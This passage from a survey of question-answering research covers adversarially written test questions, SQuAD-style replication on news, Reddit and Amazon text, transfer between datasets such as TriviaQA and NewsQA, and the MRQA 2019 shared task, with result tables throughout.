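| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
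| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

As the model gets stronger, human scores on the questions fall by only about 5 points, while RoBERTa's fall by 38. The human scores are probably a little too high, because they come from the same people whose answers were used to decide which questions stayed in the test.

Workers learned to avoid questions that a shortcut could answer. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written to defeat BiDAF. The longest phrase shared by question and passage averaged three words in SQuAD and two in the set written to defeat RoBERTa. The instructions may explain part of this drop, since they warned workers not to reuse words from the passage. Fewer answers were names, dates or numbers, and more questions required outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

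### A test chosen by one model's mistakes

Every question in these sets is there because a particular model got it wrong. That model scores badly by construction, whatever its general ability.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 15 of the questions they get wrong are the same. If a researcher keeps only the 30 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Keeping the 30 that B gets wrong instead would reverse the ranking.

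Some of the failures are also specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same SQuAD data with a different random starting point and order of examples. On the test questions written to defeat it, the original RoBERTa scored 5.9 F1, while the retrained versions averaged 26.7. BiDAF rose from 5.5 to 21.3 and BERT from 5.3 to 29.4. The method did not change, so a new model has to beat the retrained score before its developers can claim progress. Bartolo and colleagues suggest writing questions against several models to reduce the dependence on any one of them.

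Retraining doesn't remove all of the bias. RoBERTa beats BERT by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT, but BERT beats RoBERTa by 2.2 on those written against RoBERTa. The reversal persists when both models have trained on SQuAD and all three new sets, so workers seem to have found weaknesses specific to each architecture. The questions written against BiDAF allow a fairer comparison, because neither model was used to select them. RoBERTa leads by 3.8 points on those questions.

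The same caution applies when a model screens questions after people have written them, as with HotpotQA. Bartolo and colleagues call this adversarial filtering and distinguish it from their own method, in which writers can use the model's answers to probe for weaknesses.

### Training on questions written against a model

A test built to defeat an old model might become useless when a better one arrives. To see whether its questions would still be useful for training, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The ordinary SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones. DROP, which often requires comparisons, and Natural Questions are out-of-domain tests, restricted to questions whose answer is a single span. All scores are F1.

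| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, raised RoBERTa's score on the hardest set from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised it only slightly more, to 41.0. The hard questions must therefore have something in common that RoBERTa can learn, whichever model the workers were trying to beat. BiDAF couldn't learn it, and scored no more than 17 F1 on the new tests when trained on any of the new sets. Its SQuAD score also fell,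 from 54.3 to about 20.

Bartolo and colleagues concluded that such data generalises well to ordinary questions. After training on the questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points on SQuAD and gained 4.1 on Natural Questions. However, both scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger, and the loss on SQuAD reached 10.7 points with RoBERTa in the loop. Adding the new questions to the full SQuAD training set avoided this loss, and RoBERTa trained on the combined data scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 52.7 on the hardest set.

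### The comparison with ordinary questions

The workers who wrote these questions were not the ones who wrote SQuAD, and they had passed a screening test, so a difference between the two kinds of training data could come from the workers rather than the model in the loop. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this problem by assigning workers at random. Some tried to fool BERT-large, some ELECTRA-large, and the rest wrote questions with no model present. All saw the same passages, the openings of Wikipedia articles, and received the same base pay. Those facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

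The researchers made three training sets of equal size. The first contained the 11,300 questions from the BERT group that had fooled the model, the second was a random sample of all the questions that group wrote, and the third came from the ordinary questions. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets. These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa-large after training on each set.

| Training questions | Bartolo's set against RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
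|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 38.9 | 82.2 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Adversarial, random choice | 31.6 | 51.2 | 81.4 | 56.1 | 52.5 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial, fooled BERT | 32.2 | 46.8 | 77.6 | 50.7 | 45.9 | 56.6 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models on tests that researchers had also built against a model, such as DROP, but generally hurt them on other tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on 12 datasets from the competition that Fisch and colleagues organised. BERT did significantly better on nine of them when it was trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, and on six of those nine the difference was more than ten points of exact match.

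The BERT results are less reliable than the RoBERTa ones. Over ten runs, BERT's SQuAD score after training on the questions that had fooled it varied with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 after training on ordinary questions. Some of BERT's deficit may reflect unstable training. RoBERTa's SQuAD scores varied by only about half a point, and it still lost 4.6 points on SQuAD and more than 11 on NewsQA.

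The mix of questions may explain the harm. Workers who write questions against a model stop asking the kinds it answers easily. An ordinary development set contained 148 "when" questions, while a set of the same size made up of questions that had fooled BERT contained only 50. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets little practice with a kind of question that is common elsewhere. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model makes the imbalance worse, which would explain why training on a random sample of the workers' questions usually gave better results than training on those alone.

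The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Apart from SQuAD, Natural Questions was the only test Bartolo and colleagues used that was built without a model. On that test, Kaushik and colleagues also found little difference between training on ordinary questions and training on a random sample of adversarial ones, perhaps because their passages came from the same dataset. The large losses they found were on datasets that Bartolo and colleagues didn't test. Kaushik and colleagues also used only strong models in the loop, and Bartolo and colleagues had already found that stronger models produce data that transfers less well to ordinary questions.

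The randomised study is the better guide to what workers should be paid to write, and its results favour ordinary questions unless the model will face adversarial ones. The choice matters less when there is already plenty of ordinary data. After Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing examples to each training set, RoBERTa scored 81.8 on SQuAD with the random sample of adversarial questions and 82.7 with the new ordinary ones. On DROP, the adversarial questions still led by about 4 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers could edit existing questions until the model fails. This might preserve more of the original variety than writing new ones.

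## SQuAD-style questions on news, Reddit posts and product reviews

A company that uses a SQuAD model on newspaper articles or customer reviews would mostly get ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. To test models on this kind of text, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on four sources and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. The models' F1 scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by at most 3.0.

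### The four test sets

| Test set | Source | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | Articles from the list that SQuAD drew on | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles published in 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

None of the new Wikipedia articles appears in SQuAD's training or development data. The researchers used the version of each article from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later changes to Wikipedia wouldn't affect the comparison.

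Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia's, so the researchers joined some of them to the next paragraph before matching passage lengths to SQuAD's. For Reddit, they put each post's title before its text and replaced links with a marker.

Miller and colleagues made two changes to the original procedure for collecting questions. They hired people directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, because the platform that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used to manage the work no longer existed. They also gave each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article, because workers preferred shorter jobs.

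The questions look much like SQuAD's. One Times passage quotes someone who remembers that Robert F. Kennedy had 11 children and was himself the seventh of nine. A worker asked how many kids Kennedy had. A model that only looked for a number would have to choose among "11", "seventh" and "nine".

The models ran on the platform that hosts SQuAD submissions, with the same weights and settings as in their original evaluation. A few failed to run on at least one test set, so the averages for the four sources cover slightly different groups of models.

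### Whether reuse had inflated the SQuAD scores

A model may have an advantage on the old test questions because developers kept the designs that scored well on them. Miller and colleagues call this advantage the adaptivity gap. They call the effect of a new source or procedure the distribution gap, and the effect of chance variation in the new questions the generalisation gap.

On the new Wikipedia set, the margin of error from chance averages just 0.6 F1, so only the adaptivity gap, the effect of reusing the old test set, could cause a large drop. Scores on the two sets differed by 1.5 F1 on average, and 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their old result. Even if reuse caused the whole difference, it would be tiny compared with the rise of more than 40 points since the first SQuAD model.

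The result on new Wikipedia articles also helps to interpret the other test sets. If a model scores 90 on SQuAD, 88.5 on new Wikipedia articles and 76 on Reddit, then reuse of the test set, chance and small changes in procedure account for about 1.5 of the 14 points it loses on Reddit. The change from Wikipedia to Reddit text accounts for the other 12.5.

On the new Wikipedia articles, the version of BiDAF in AllenNLP, a public software library, lost 0.7 points, while the later models BERT-Large and XLNet lost 1.9 and 2.7. People who answered the same questions also lost 2.7 points. The new questions may be slightly harder, or their reference answers slightly less consistent, which would lower a strong reader's score more than a weak one's. This explanation is more likely than overfitting to the old test. Overfitting would also make later models lose more, because they have had more chances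 to benefit from earlier test scores, but it would not explain the drop for people, who had not been selected for high scores on that test.

People found the new questions harder than the old ones, so it is also unlikely that easier questions hid a larger adaptivity gap. Miller and colleagues add that overfitting should make scores on the new questions level off as SQuAD scores continue to rise, but they found no levelling off.

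They also compared models' scores on SQuAD's public development questions with their scores on the private test. Developers constantly use the development questions to choose between designs, but the two scores matched closely for all but three models, whose developers had included those questions in the training data.

The margin of 0.6 points is probably too small, because it seems to have been calculated as if every question were an independent draw. The new Wikipedia questions come from only 48 articles, about 165 questions each, so a few unusually hard articles could shift the result by more than 0.6 points. The Reddit questions come from nearly 2,000 posts, about five questions each.

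### How much the models lost

The table gives F1 scores for some of the best-known models. SpanBERT is a version of BERT trained to predict whole spans of missing text, and XLNet-123 is another submission based on XLNet.

| Model | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
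| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

Except for XLNet, the models in the table score about the same on Times articles as on new Wikipedia articles, or up to three points lower. On Reddit and Amazon, even the best of them score below 86. A SQuAD score is therefore a reasonable estimate of accuracy on newspaper articles, but it is far higher than the accuracy to expect on posts and reviews.

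The stronger models lost fewer points. BERT-Large fell by 11.9 on Amazon and BiDAF by 21.0, so BERT-Large's lead grew from 15.5 points to 24.6. In general, models with higher SQuAD scores also did better on the new sets. But BERT-Large's shortfall from a perfect score grew proportionally more than BiDAF's. It rose from 7.3 points on SQuAD to 19.2 on Amazon, a factor of 2.6, while BiDAF's grew by a factor of 1.9.

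Exact match fell more than F1, dropping an average of 5.75 points on the Times, 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. Some of the extra drop comes from answers that overlap with the reference but start or end in the wrong place.

### XLNet's answers outside Wikipedia

XLNet had the highest SQuAD score of all the models tested, but on the Times questions its F1 fell by 10.7 points and it ranked 34th. Its exact match fell from 89.9 to 50.9, and only two of the 104 models in that comparison did worse.

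| Exact match | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 89.9 | 84.2 | 50.9 | 43.1 | 53.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| BERT-Large | 86.6 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 68.9 | 66.6 |

On the Times questions, XLNet's F1 is 33.5 points higher than its exact-match score, compared with 7.6 points for BERT-Large. XLNet must therefore have found roughly the right place in many passages but returned a few words too many or too few. XLNet-123 did not have this problem, so the XLNet method itself can't be the cause.

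Newspapers and websites often use curly quotation marks and other characters that software can mishandle. Miller and colleagues converted these to a standard form, but the large drop remained, and they don't identify the cause. A technical fault in how this submission extracts answers seems more likely than an inability to understand newspapers. Nobody would have noticed such a fault on Wikipedia, where XLNet's exact-match score was normal. Whatever the cause, a user who chose the top model on the leaderboard would have got the exact answer to only about half of the Times questions.

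### People on the same questions

To set a human baseline, three of the four researchers practised on SQuAD training questions, then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set, using the same web page as the crowdworkers. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, a score that has since served as an estimate of the highest one can reasonably expect. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), which compares over 350 models, uses SQuAD as its reference dataset partly because this ceiling is fairly well understood.

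The three people lost an average of 0.1 F1 on the Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They also lost 2.7 on new Wikipedia articles, so their losses on Reddit and Amazon may have little to do with the kind of text. Relative to the new Wikipedia articles, people's F1 fell by only 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while the models' fell by roughly 12 and 16.

People's average exact-match score fell from 89.4 on SQuAD to 83.7 on new Wikipedia articles, 80.6 on Reddit posts and 80.1 on Amazon reviews. People evidently found it harder to agree on the exact boundaries of an answer in posts and reviews, so the models probably missed some exact matches there for reasons other than misunderstanding the text. But the models lost more than twice as many points as people did.

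The human scores rule out unanswerable questions and wrong reference answers as the explanation for the models' losses. If 14% of the Reddit questions had these flaws, no reader could score above about 86, but people scored 92. The questions could still be harder in ways that affect models more than people. The three researchers had spent years reading all sorts of text and probably knew about kitchen appliances and online arguments, whereas the models had learned to answer questions only from Wikipedia paragraphs. The result shows that the questions can be answered from the passages, but not that a person trained as narrowly as the models would have done better.

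### Testing possible explanations

Miller and colleagues checked whether the new test sets contain a higher proportion of the question types that models already answer poorly on SQuAD. If so, models could answer each type as well as before and still get a lower average score.

To estimate this effect, they sorted the SQuAD development questions into groups and measured a model's F1 on each one. They then calculated what the model would score if its accuracy within each group stayed the same and only the sizes of the groups changed. If $F_k$ is the model's F1 on group $k$ in SQuAD, and $q_k$ is that group's share of the new test set, the predicted score is

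$$\hat{F} = \sum_k q_k F_k$$

In an example from the study, half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases and half are places. A model scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places, so its overall score is 87.5. If a new test set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5. If the model actually scores 73.5, it has lost 14 points. Five of those come from the different mix of answers, and the other nine come from the model doing worse on noun phrases or places than it did on SQuAD.

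The actual answers differ less than in this example. More of the Times answers are people, and more of the Amazon answers are adjective phrases. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicts an average loss of 2 to 3 points, compared with an actual loss of 14.0.

The researchers made the same calculation for syntactic divergence, which measures how much a question's grammatical structure differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Word matching tends to be easier when the two structures are similar. The calculation predicted a loss of 1.9 points on Reddit.

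For the type of reasoning, they labelled 192 random questions from each test set by hand. A question could have more than one label.

| Share of questions (%) | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a synonym | 39.1 | 39.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Using outside knowledge to match the wording | 8.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Matching a different sentence structure | 62.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
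| Combining several sentences | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Question is ambiguous | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Reweighting barely changed the scores, so the change in reasoning explained virtually none of the loss. The need to combine sentences can't be the main cause, because it is as common in the Times questions as in the Amazon ones, yet models lost over four times as many points on Amazon. Outside knowledge fits the pattern better, since questions often require it only in the two sources with large losses.

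That estimate is rough, since 8.3% of 192 is only 16 questions, too few to measure how well a model handles outside knowledge. But a better estimate would probably not change the conclusion. If models scored 20 points lower on questions that required outside knowledge than on the rest, raising the share of such questions by 12 percentage points would lower the average by only 2.4 points.

Passage length doesn't explain the losses either. The test passages match SQuAD's in character count, but those from Reddit and Amazon have slightly more words, and all three sources outside Wikipedia have a few more passages with many sentences. Miller and colleagues repeated the calculation with passages grouped by word count and then by sentence count, and neither difference explained the drop in scores.

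Finally, the researchers checked for faulty questions in the new Wikipedia and Amazon sets. They accepted any question on which all three crowdworkers had given the same answer, and inspected more than 1,800 others in each set by hand. They removed 85 Wikipedia questions and 46 Amazon questions, along with some wrong answers to the questions they kept. After this cleaning, the models' average score rose by 0.86 points on Wikipedia and fell by 0.09 points on Amazon, so faulty questions can't explain the 17.4-point loss on Amazon.

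### What could account for the rest

Answer type and syntactic divergence together account for at most about five of the 14 points that models lost on Reddit, leaving at least nine unexplained. The unexplained part is probably larger, because a change in answer type often changes the structure of the question too, and adding the two estimates would then count the same effect twice.

The researchers grouped the questions by how many crowdworkers had given the same answer, and found that models' scores fell proportionally less when more crowdworkers agreed. The losses are therefore concentrated on questions that are subtle or ambiguous, or whose answers have no obvious boundaries. The questions are still fair, since people scored 92 F1 on them, but the pattern suggests that models do badly on unfamiliar text mainly when the answer isn't straightforward.

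Reweighting can only test features that are common enough in SQuAD to measure a model's accuracy on them. Reddit posts and reviews often contain slang, spelling mistakes and personal stories, and their writers may assume that readers already know the topic. These features are rare in edited Wikipedia paragraphs, so there is no group of SQuAD questions to reweight. Any of them could be responsible for the lower accuracy on posts and reviews. The good results on the Times, which is also edited, are consistent with this, but with only three new sources, they are equally consistent with almost any other difference between newspapers and posts or reviews.

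Miller and colleagues leave open why models do so much better on the Times than on Reddit and Amazon. Researchers could test whether informal writing is a cause by correcting the spelling and grammar of Reddit posts, keeping the questions and answers the same, and running the models on both versions. If scores rose sharply on the corrected posts, informal writing would explain much of the gap. If they hardly changed, the cause would more likely be the topics, the way the posts are organised or the questions people ask about them.

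## Transfer between question-answering datasets and training on several at once

Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the text. A dataset built by another group usually differs from SQuAD in its passages, its question writers and its rules for marking answers, and a SQuAD model's scores can fall much further on it. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama and colleagues (2019) found that a BERT model trained on SQuAD scored 86.5 F1 on SQuAD but only 35.6 on TriviaQA.

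### How the datasets differ

The table compares SQuAD with four other datasets, in the versions that Fisch and colleagues prepared for their competition.

| Dataset | Who asked the questions | Passages | Average passage (tokens) | Had the asker seen the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia paragraphs | 137 | Yes |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | 599 | No, only a headline and summary |
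| TriviaQA | Quiz writers | Results of a web search | 784 | No |
| Natural Questions | Google users | Parts of Wikipedia pages | 153 | No |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Abstracts of research articles | 248 | No |

Fisch and colleagues cut every passage off at 800 tokens, so TriviaQA's average length of 784 tokens means most of its documents were longer than the limit. A passage that long contains far more wrong spans than a SQuAD paragraph. The people who wrote TriviaQA's questions also hadn't seen the passages and couldn't borrow their wording, so matching words between question and passage is less likely to lead to the answer.

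The datasets also differ in how the answers were marked. SQuAD's crowdworkers highlighted them in the text. Nobody did this for TriviaQA or BioASQ, so the conversion program searched each passage for the answer string and treated every occurrence as correct, which is called distant supervision. If the answer is "Paris", the program marks the word as correct even in a sentence about a Paris fashion show that doesn't answer the question.

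Answer length also differs between datasets. In QuAC, one crowdworker asks another questions about a Wikipedia article, and the second replies with excerpts from it. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) reports that answers average 14 words in QuAC and 3 in SQuAD. If a model trained on SQuAD found the right place in a QuAC passage but returned only 3 of the answer's 14 words, its precision would be 1 and its recall 3/14. Its F1 would be about 35 out of 100 and its exact match 0, solely because its answer was the length of an average SQuAD answer.

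People agree less on the answers in some datasets than in others. *MULTIQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) reports that NewsQA's creators measured human performance at 46.5 exact match and 69.4 F1. A model that scores 60 F1 on NewsQA is therefore much closer to human performance than a model with the same score on SQuAD.

A transfer score means little without a reference point. The most useful one is the score of the same kind of model trained on the target dataset. Ambiguous questions and inconsistent answers lower both scores, so the gap between them measures what SQuAD training leaves out better than the transfer score alone. The gap reflects the target dataset's conventions, such as how long an answer should be, as well as any difference in reading skill.

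To isolate the effect of the source text, Talmor and Berant also paired the same TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia pages, Google snippets and text from Bing. BERT trained on the Wikipedia version scored 48.4 exact match on the Google version, compared with 60.7 for BERT trained on Google snippets. On the Wikipedia version, BERT trained on Google snippets scored 43.3, compared with 50.1 for BERT trained on Wikipedia. Changing only the passage source therefore lowered exact match by 7 to 12 points. Going from Google to Bing did not lower the score, presumably because the two kinds of text are so similar.

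### What SQuAD-trained models score elsewhere

Yogatama and colleagues tested their SQuAD-trained BERT on four other datasets, including QA-SRL and QA-ZRE. Questions in QA-SRL are about the parts of a single sentence, such as who did something. Questions in QA-ZRE are made from facts using templates, such as where a given person was educated. The researchers also trained one BERT model on all five datasets and two natural language inference datasets at once.

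| Test dataset (F1) | BERT trained on SQuAD | BERT trained on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 |

The SQuAD model scores almost the same on QuAC and QA-ZRE, but training on QuAC and the other datasets raised the QuAC score by only 3.8 points and the QA-ZRE score by 32.9. The SQuAD model was therefore already close to what BERT could achieve on QuAC. The TriviaQA scores come from only 300 questions and could be off by several points, but chance can't explain a gap of 37 points.

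In a larger comparison, Talmor and Berant trained BERT-base separately on six sources, using 75,000 examples from each so that the size of a dataset couldn't explain how well it transferred. The table gives the results for the model trained on SQuAD, and its last column shows the results for BERT trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| Test dataset | Questions and passages | Trained on SQuAD (EM) | Trained on the test dataset (EM) |
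|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers' questions on news | 31.8 | 46.0 |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | Quiz questions on Wikipedia pages | 33.4 | 50.1 |
| TriviaQA (Google) | Quiz questions on web snippets | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues on web snippets | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine two Wikipedia paragraphs | 11.8 | 24.2 |
| CQ | Google queries on web snippets | 23.6 | 30.8 |
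| ComplexWebQuestions | Questions in several steps on web snippets | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| ComQA | Questions from an online forum on web snippets | 20.0 | 51.6 |
| DROP | Questions about quantities on Wikipedia | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| WikiHop | Database queries on Wikipedia | 4.6 | 52.9 |

The SQuAD model reached about two thirds of the reference score on NewsQA and on TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages. It did worst on WikiHop, with 9% of the reference score, and on SearchQA, with 16%. Transfer to DROP is hard to judge because most of its answers aren't spans of the passage and even a model trained on it scored only 17.9.

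The best transfer between large datasets was from SearchQA to TriviaQA with Google snippets, where BERT scored 53.2, or 88% of the reference score. Both datasets consist of trivia questions to be answered from search results. NewsQA was the best source for SQuAD. BERT trained on NewsQA reached 60.4 exact match on SQuAD, compared with 78.0 when trained on SQuAD. Even with the best source for each test dataset, scores averaged 31.5% lower than with training on the dataset itself.

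WikiHop's passages come from Wikipedia, as SQuAD's do, but its questions are entity-relation pairs rather than English sentences. BERT trained only on SQuAD scored 4.6 on WikiHop, and further training on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples raised its score to 48.2. BERT trained on the WikiHop examples alone scored slightly higher, at 52.9. The low transfer score therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the questions, and SQuAD training did not help once the model had learned that form.

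Pretraining helped most where the passages resembled BERT's pretraining text. Talmor and Berant compared BERT with DocQA, an improved version of BiDAF that has no such pretraining. After training on SQuAD, BERT scored 8.4 points higher than DocQA on NewsQA and 12.5 points higher on TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages, but 1.1 points lower on SearchQA's web snippets.

Sen and Saffari also used BERT-base, but trained it on SQuAD 2.0 and kept unanswerable questions in the other datasets. Each row of the table gives one model's F1 scores.

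| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

SQuAD was the best training set for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA, apart from each dataset's own training data. Its poor transfer is therefore typical of question-answering datasets. The lowest score was 10.5 F1, from the model trained on TriviaQA and tested on NewsQA.

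A program that always abstains would score about 50 in the SQuAD 2.0 column, because about half of the questions in that test set are unanswerable. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 itself scored 49.5 when Sen and Saffari deleted every word of the questions. The best score among the other models was 53.5, which is therefore weak evidence that they could answer SQuAD questions at all.

Sen and Saffari also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly. When a question shared many words with the passage, more models answered it correctly if it was answerable, but fewer recognised it if it was unanswerable. This is consistent with models still relying on the word-matching shortcut when tested on new datasets.

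Two papers can test transfer to the same dataset in very different ways. SQuAD-trained BERT scored 56.2 F1 on QuAC in Yogatama and colleagues' experiment but 20.2 in Sen and Saffari's. Yogatama and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, while Sen and Saffari kept them and ignored the earlier turns of the conversation. Scores on HotpotQA also differ widely. BERT-base scored 11.8 exact match in Talmor and Berant's test but 43.3 in Yue, Yao and Sun's *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (2022). Talmor and Berant gave the model ten paragraphs retrieved by a search system, whereas Yue and colleagues gave it only the two paragraphs the question was based on. Comparing transfer scores from different papers therefore requires first checking that the passages are the same.

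### Mixing datasets in training

Training a model on several datasets is an obvious remedy if SQuAD leaves it unprepared for other kinds of question. Talmor and Berant tried this without increasing the amount of training data. They trained a model on 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets, including SQuAD, and tested it on the five smaller datasets: CQ, ComplexWebQuestions, ComQA, WikiHop and DROP.

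| Training data | Examples | Average EM on five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75,000 | 13.1 |
| TriviaQA (Google) | 75,000 | 18.7 |
| Five datasets | 75,000 | 20.7 |
| Five datasets | 375,000 | 22.5 |

Replacing SQuAD with the mixture added 7.5 points, while using five times as much of the mixture added less than 2 more. Variety seems to matter much more than quantity, though much of the gain probably came from including passages like those in the tests. Three of the five test datasets use web snippets, as does the version of TriviaQA in the table, and training on that version alone came within 2 points of the mixture. The mixture's practical advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which source will suit the new questions.

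Talmor and Berant then trained BERT-large on the 375,000 examples and called the model MultiQA. On AddSent, the test that adds a misleading sentence to each passage, it scored 73.1 F1, compared with 66.3 for BERT-large trained only on SQuAD. It hadn't trained on any of AddSent's sentences. Passages from web searches may have helped, because they contain many sentences related to the question that don't answer it. Talmor and Berant didn't test this explanation.

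The order of training matters. When Yogatama and colleagues took a BERT model trained on SQuAD and trained it further on TriviaQA, its SQuAD score fell rapidly, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. They tried many learning rates, but no model that did well on TriviaQA kept its performance on SQuAD. Drawing each batch of examples from a randomly chosen dataset avoided the problem. The BERT model trained this way scored 72.5 on TriviaQA and lost only 1.1 points on SQuAD.

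### The MRQA 2019 shared task

Fisch and colleagues turned the idea into a competition called MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering). Teams could train only on SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the organisers ranked them by average F1 on twelve other datasets. Teams had development questions to guide their choices for six of these, including BioASQ and DROP. They didn't know what the other six were until the competition ended. The hidden datasets included children's stories, lecture transcripts and paragraphs from a biology textbook.

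Every dataset used SQuAD's span format, so a model wouldn't fail merely because it had never seen, say, a multiple-choice question. But removing the options from an exam question could make a second phrase in the passage a reasonable answer, so the organisers checked random examples by hand. They also dropped unanswerable questions, so a high score in the competition doesn't show that a system can tell when to abstain.

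Ten teams entered. The table gives the results for the six that described their systems, and for the organisers' own two baselines.

| System | Pretrained model | Average F1 on twelve unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 70.8 |
| HLTC (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | XLNet | 69.0 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT-Large | 66.1 |
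| Adv. Train (42Maru and Samsung) | BERT-Large | 62.2 |
| Baseline | BERT-Large | 61.8 |
| Baseline | BERT-Base | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | BERT-Base | 56.1 |

D-Net beat the BERT-Large baseline by 11.5 points on the six datasets with development questions and by 10.0 on the six hidden ones, so tuning to the development questions explains little of its lead. Its scores ranged from 53.5 on RACE, the English exam questions, to 89.0 on RelationExtraction, whose questions come from the same source as QA-ZRE's. Its largest gain was on DROP, where it scored 61.5 to the baseline's 43.5. On BioASQ, it scored 75.3 to the baseline's 66.6.

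The results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of one difference between datasets. BERT-Large averaged 63.8 on the five test datasets whose questions people or programs produced without the passage, and 60.3 on the seven others. The higher average depends on RelationExtraction, which also has very short passages and template questions. Without it, the average for the remaining four is 58.6.

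### What helped the competitors

The choice of pretrained model made the largest difference. The four best systems all used XLNet, and the weakest of them scored 2.7 points higher than the best BERT system. D-Net also combined two different pretrained models, which probably accounts for some of its lead over Delphi. Most changes to the layers on top of the pretrained model did little. The HLTC team, for example, found that a more complex attention layer didn't help.

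How the teams sampled the training data also affected their results. Apple's team found that models fine-tuned on SearchQA or TriviaQA did relatively poorly on all the test datasets, and that using fewer examples from those two raised the overall score. Both training datasets have long passages and answers marked by distant supervision. The HLTC team got better results from shuffling the examples of all six datasets together than from training on one dataset after another, which fits Yogatama and colleagues' finding about forgetting.

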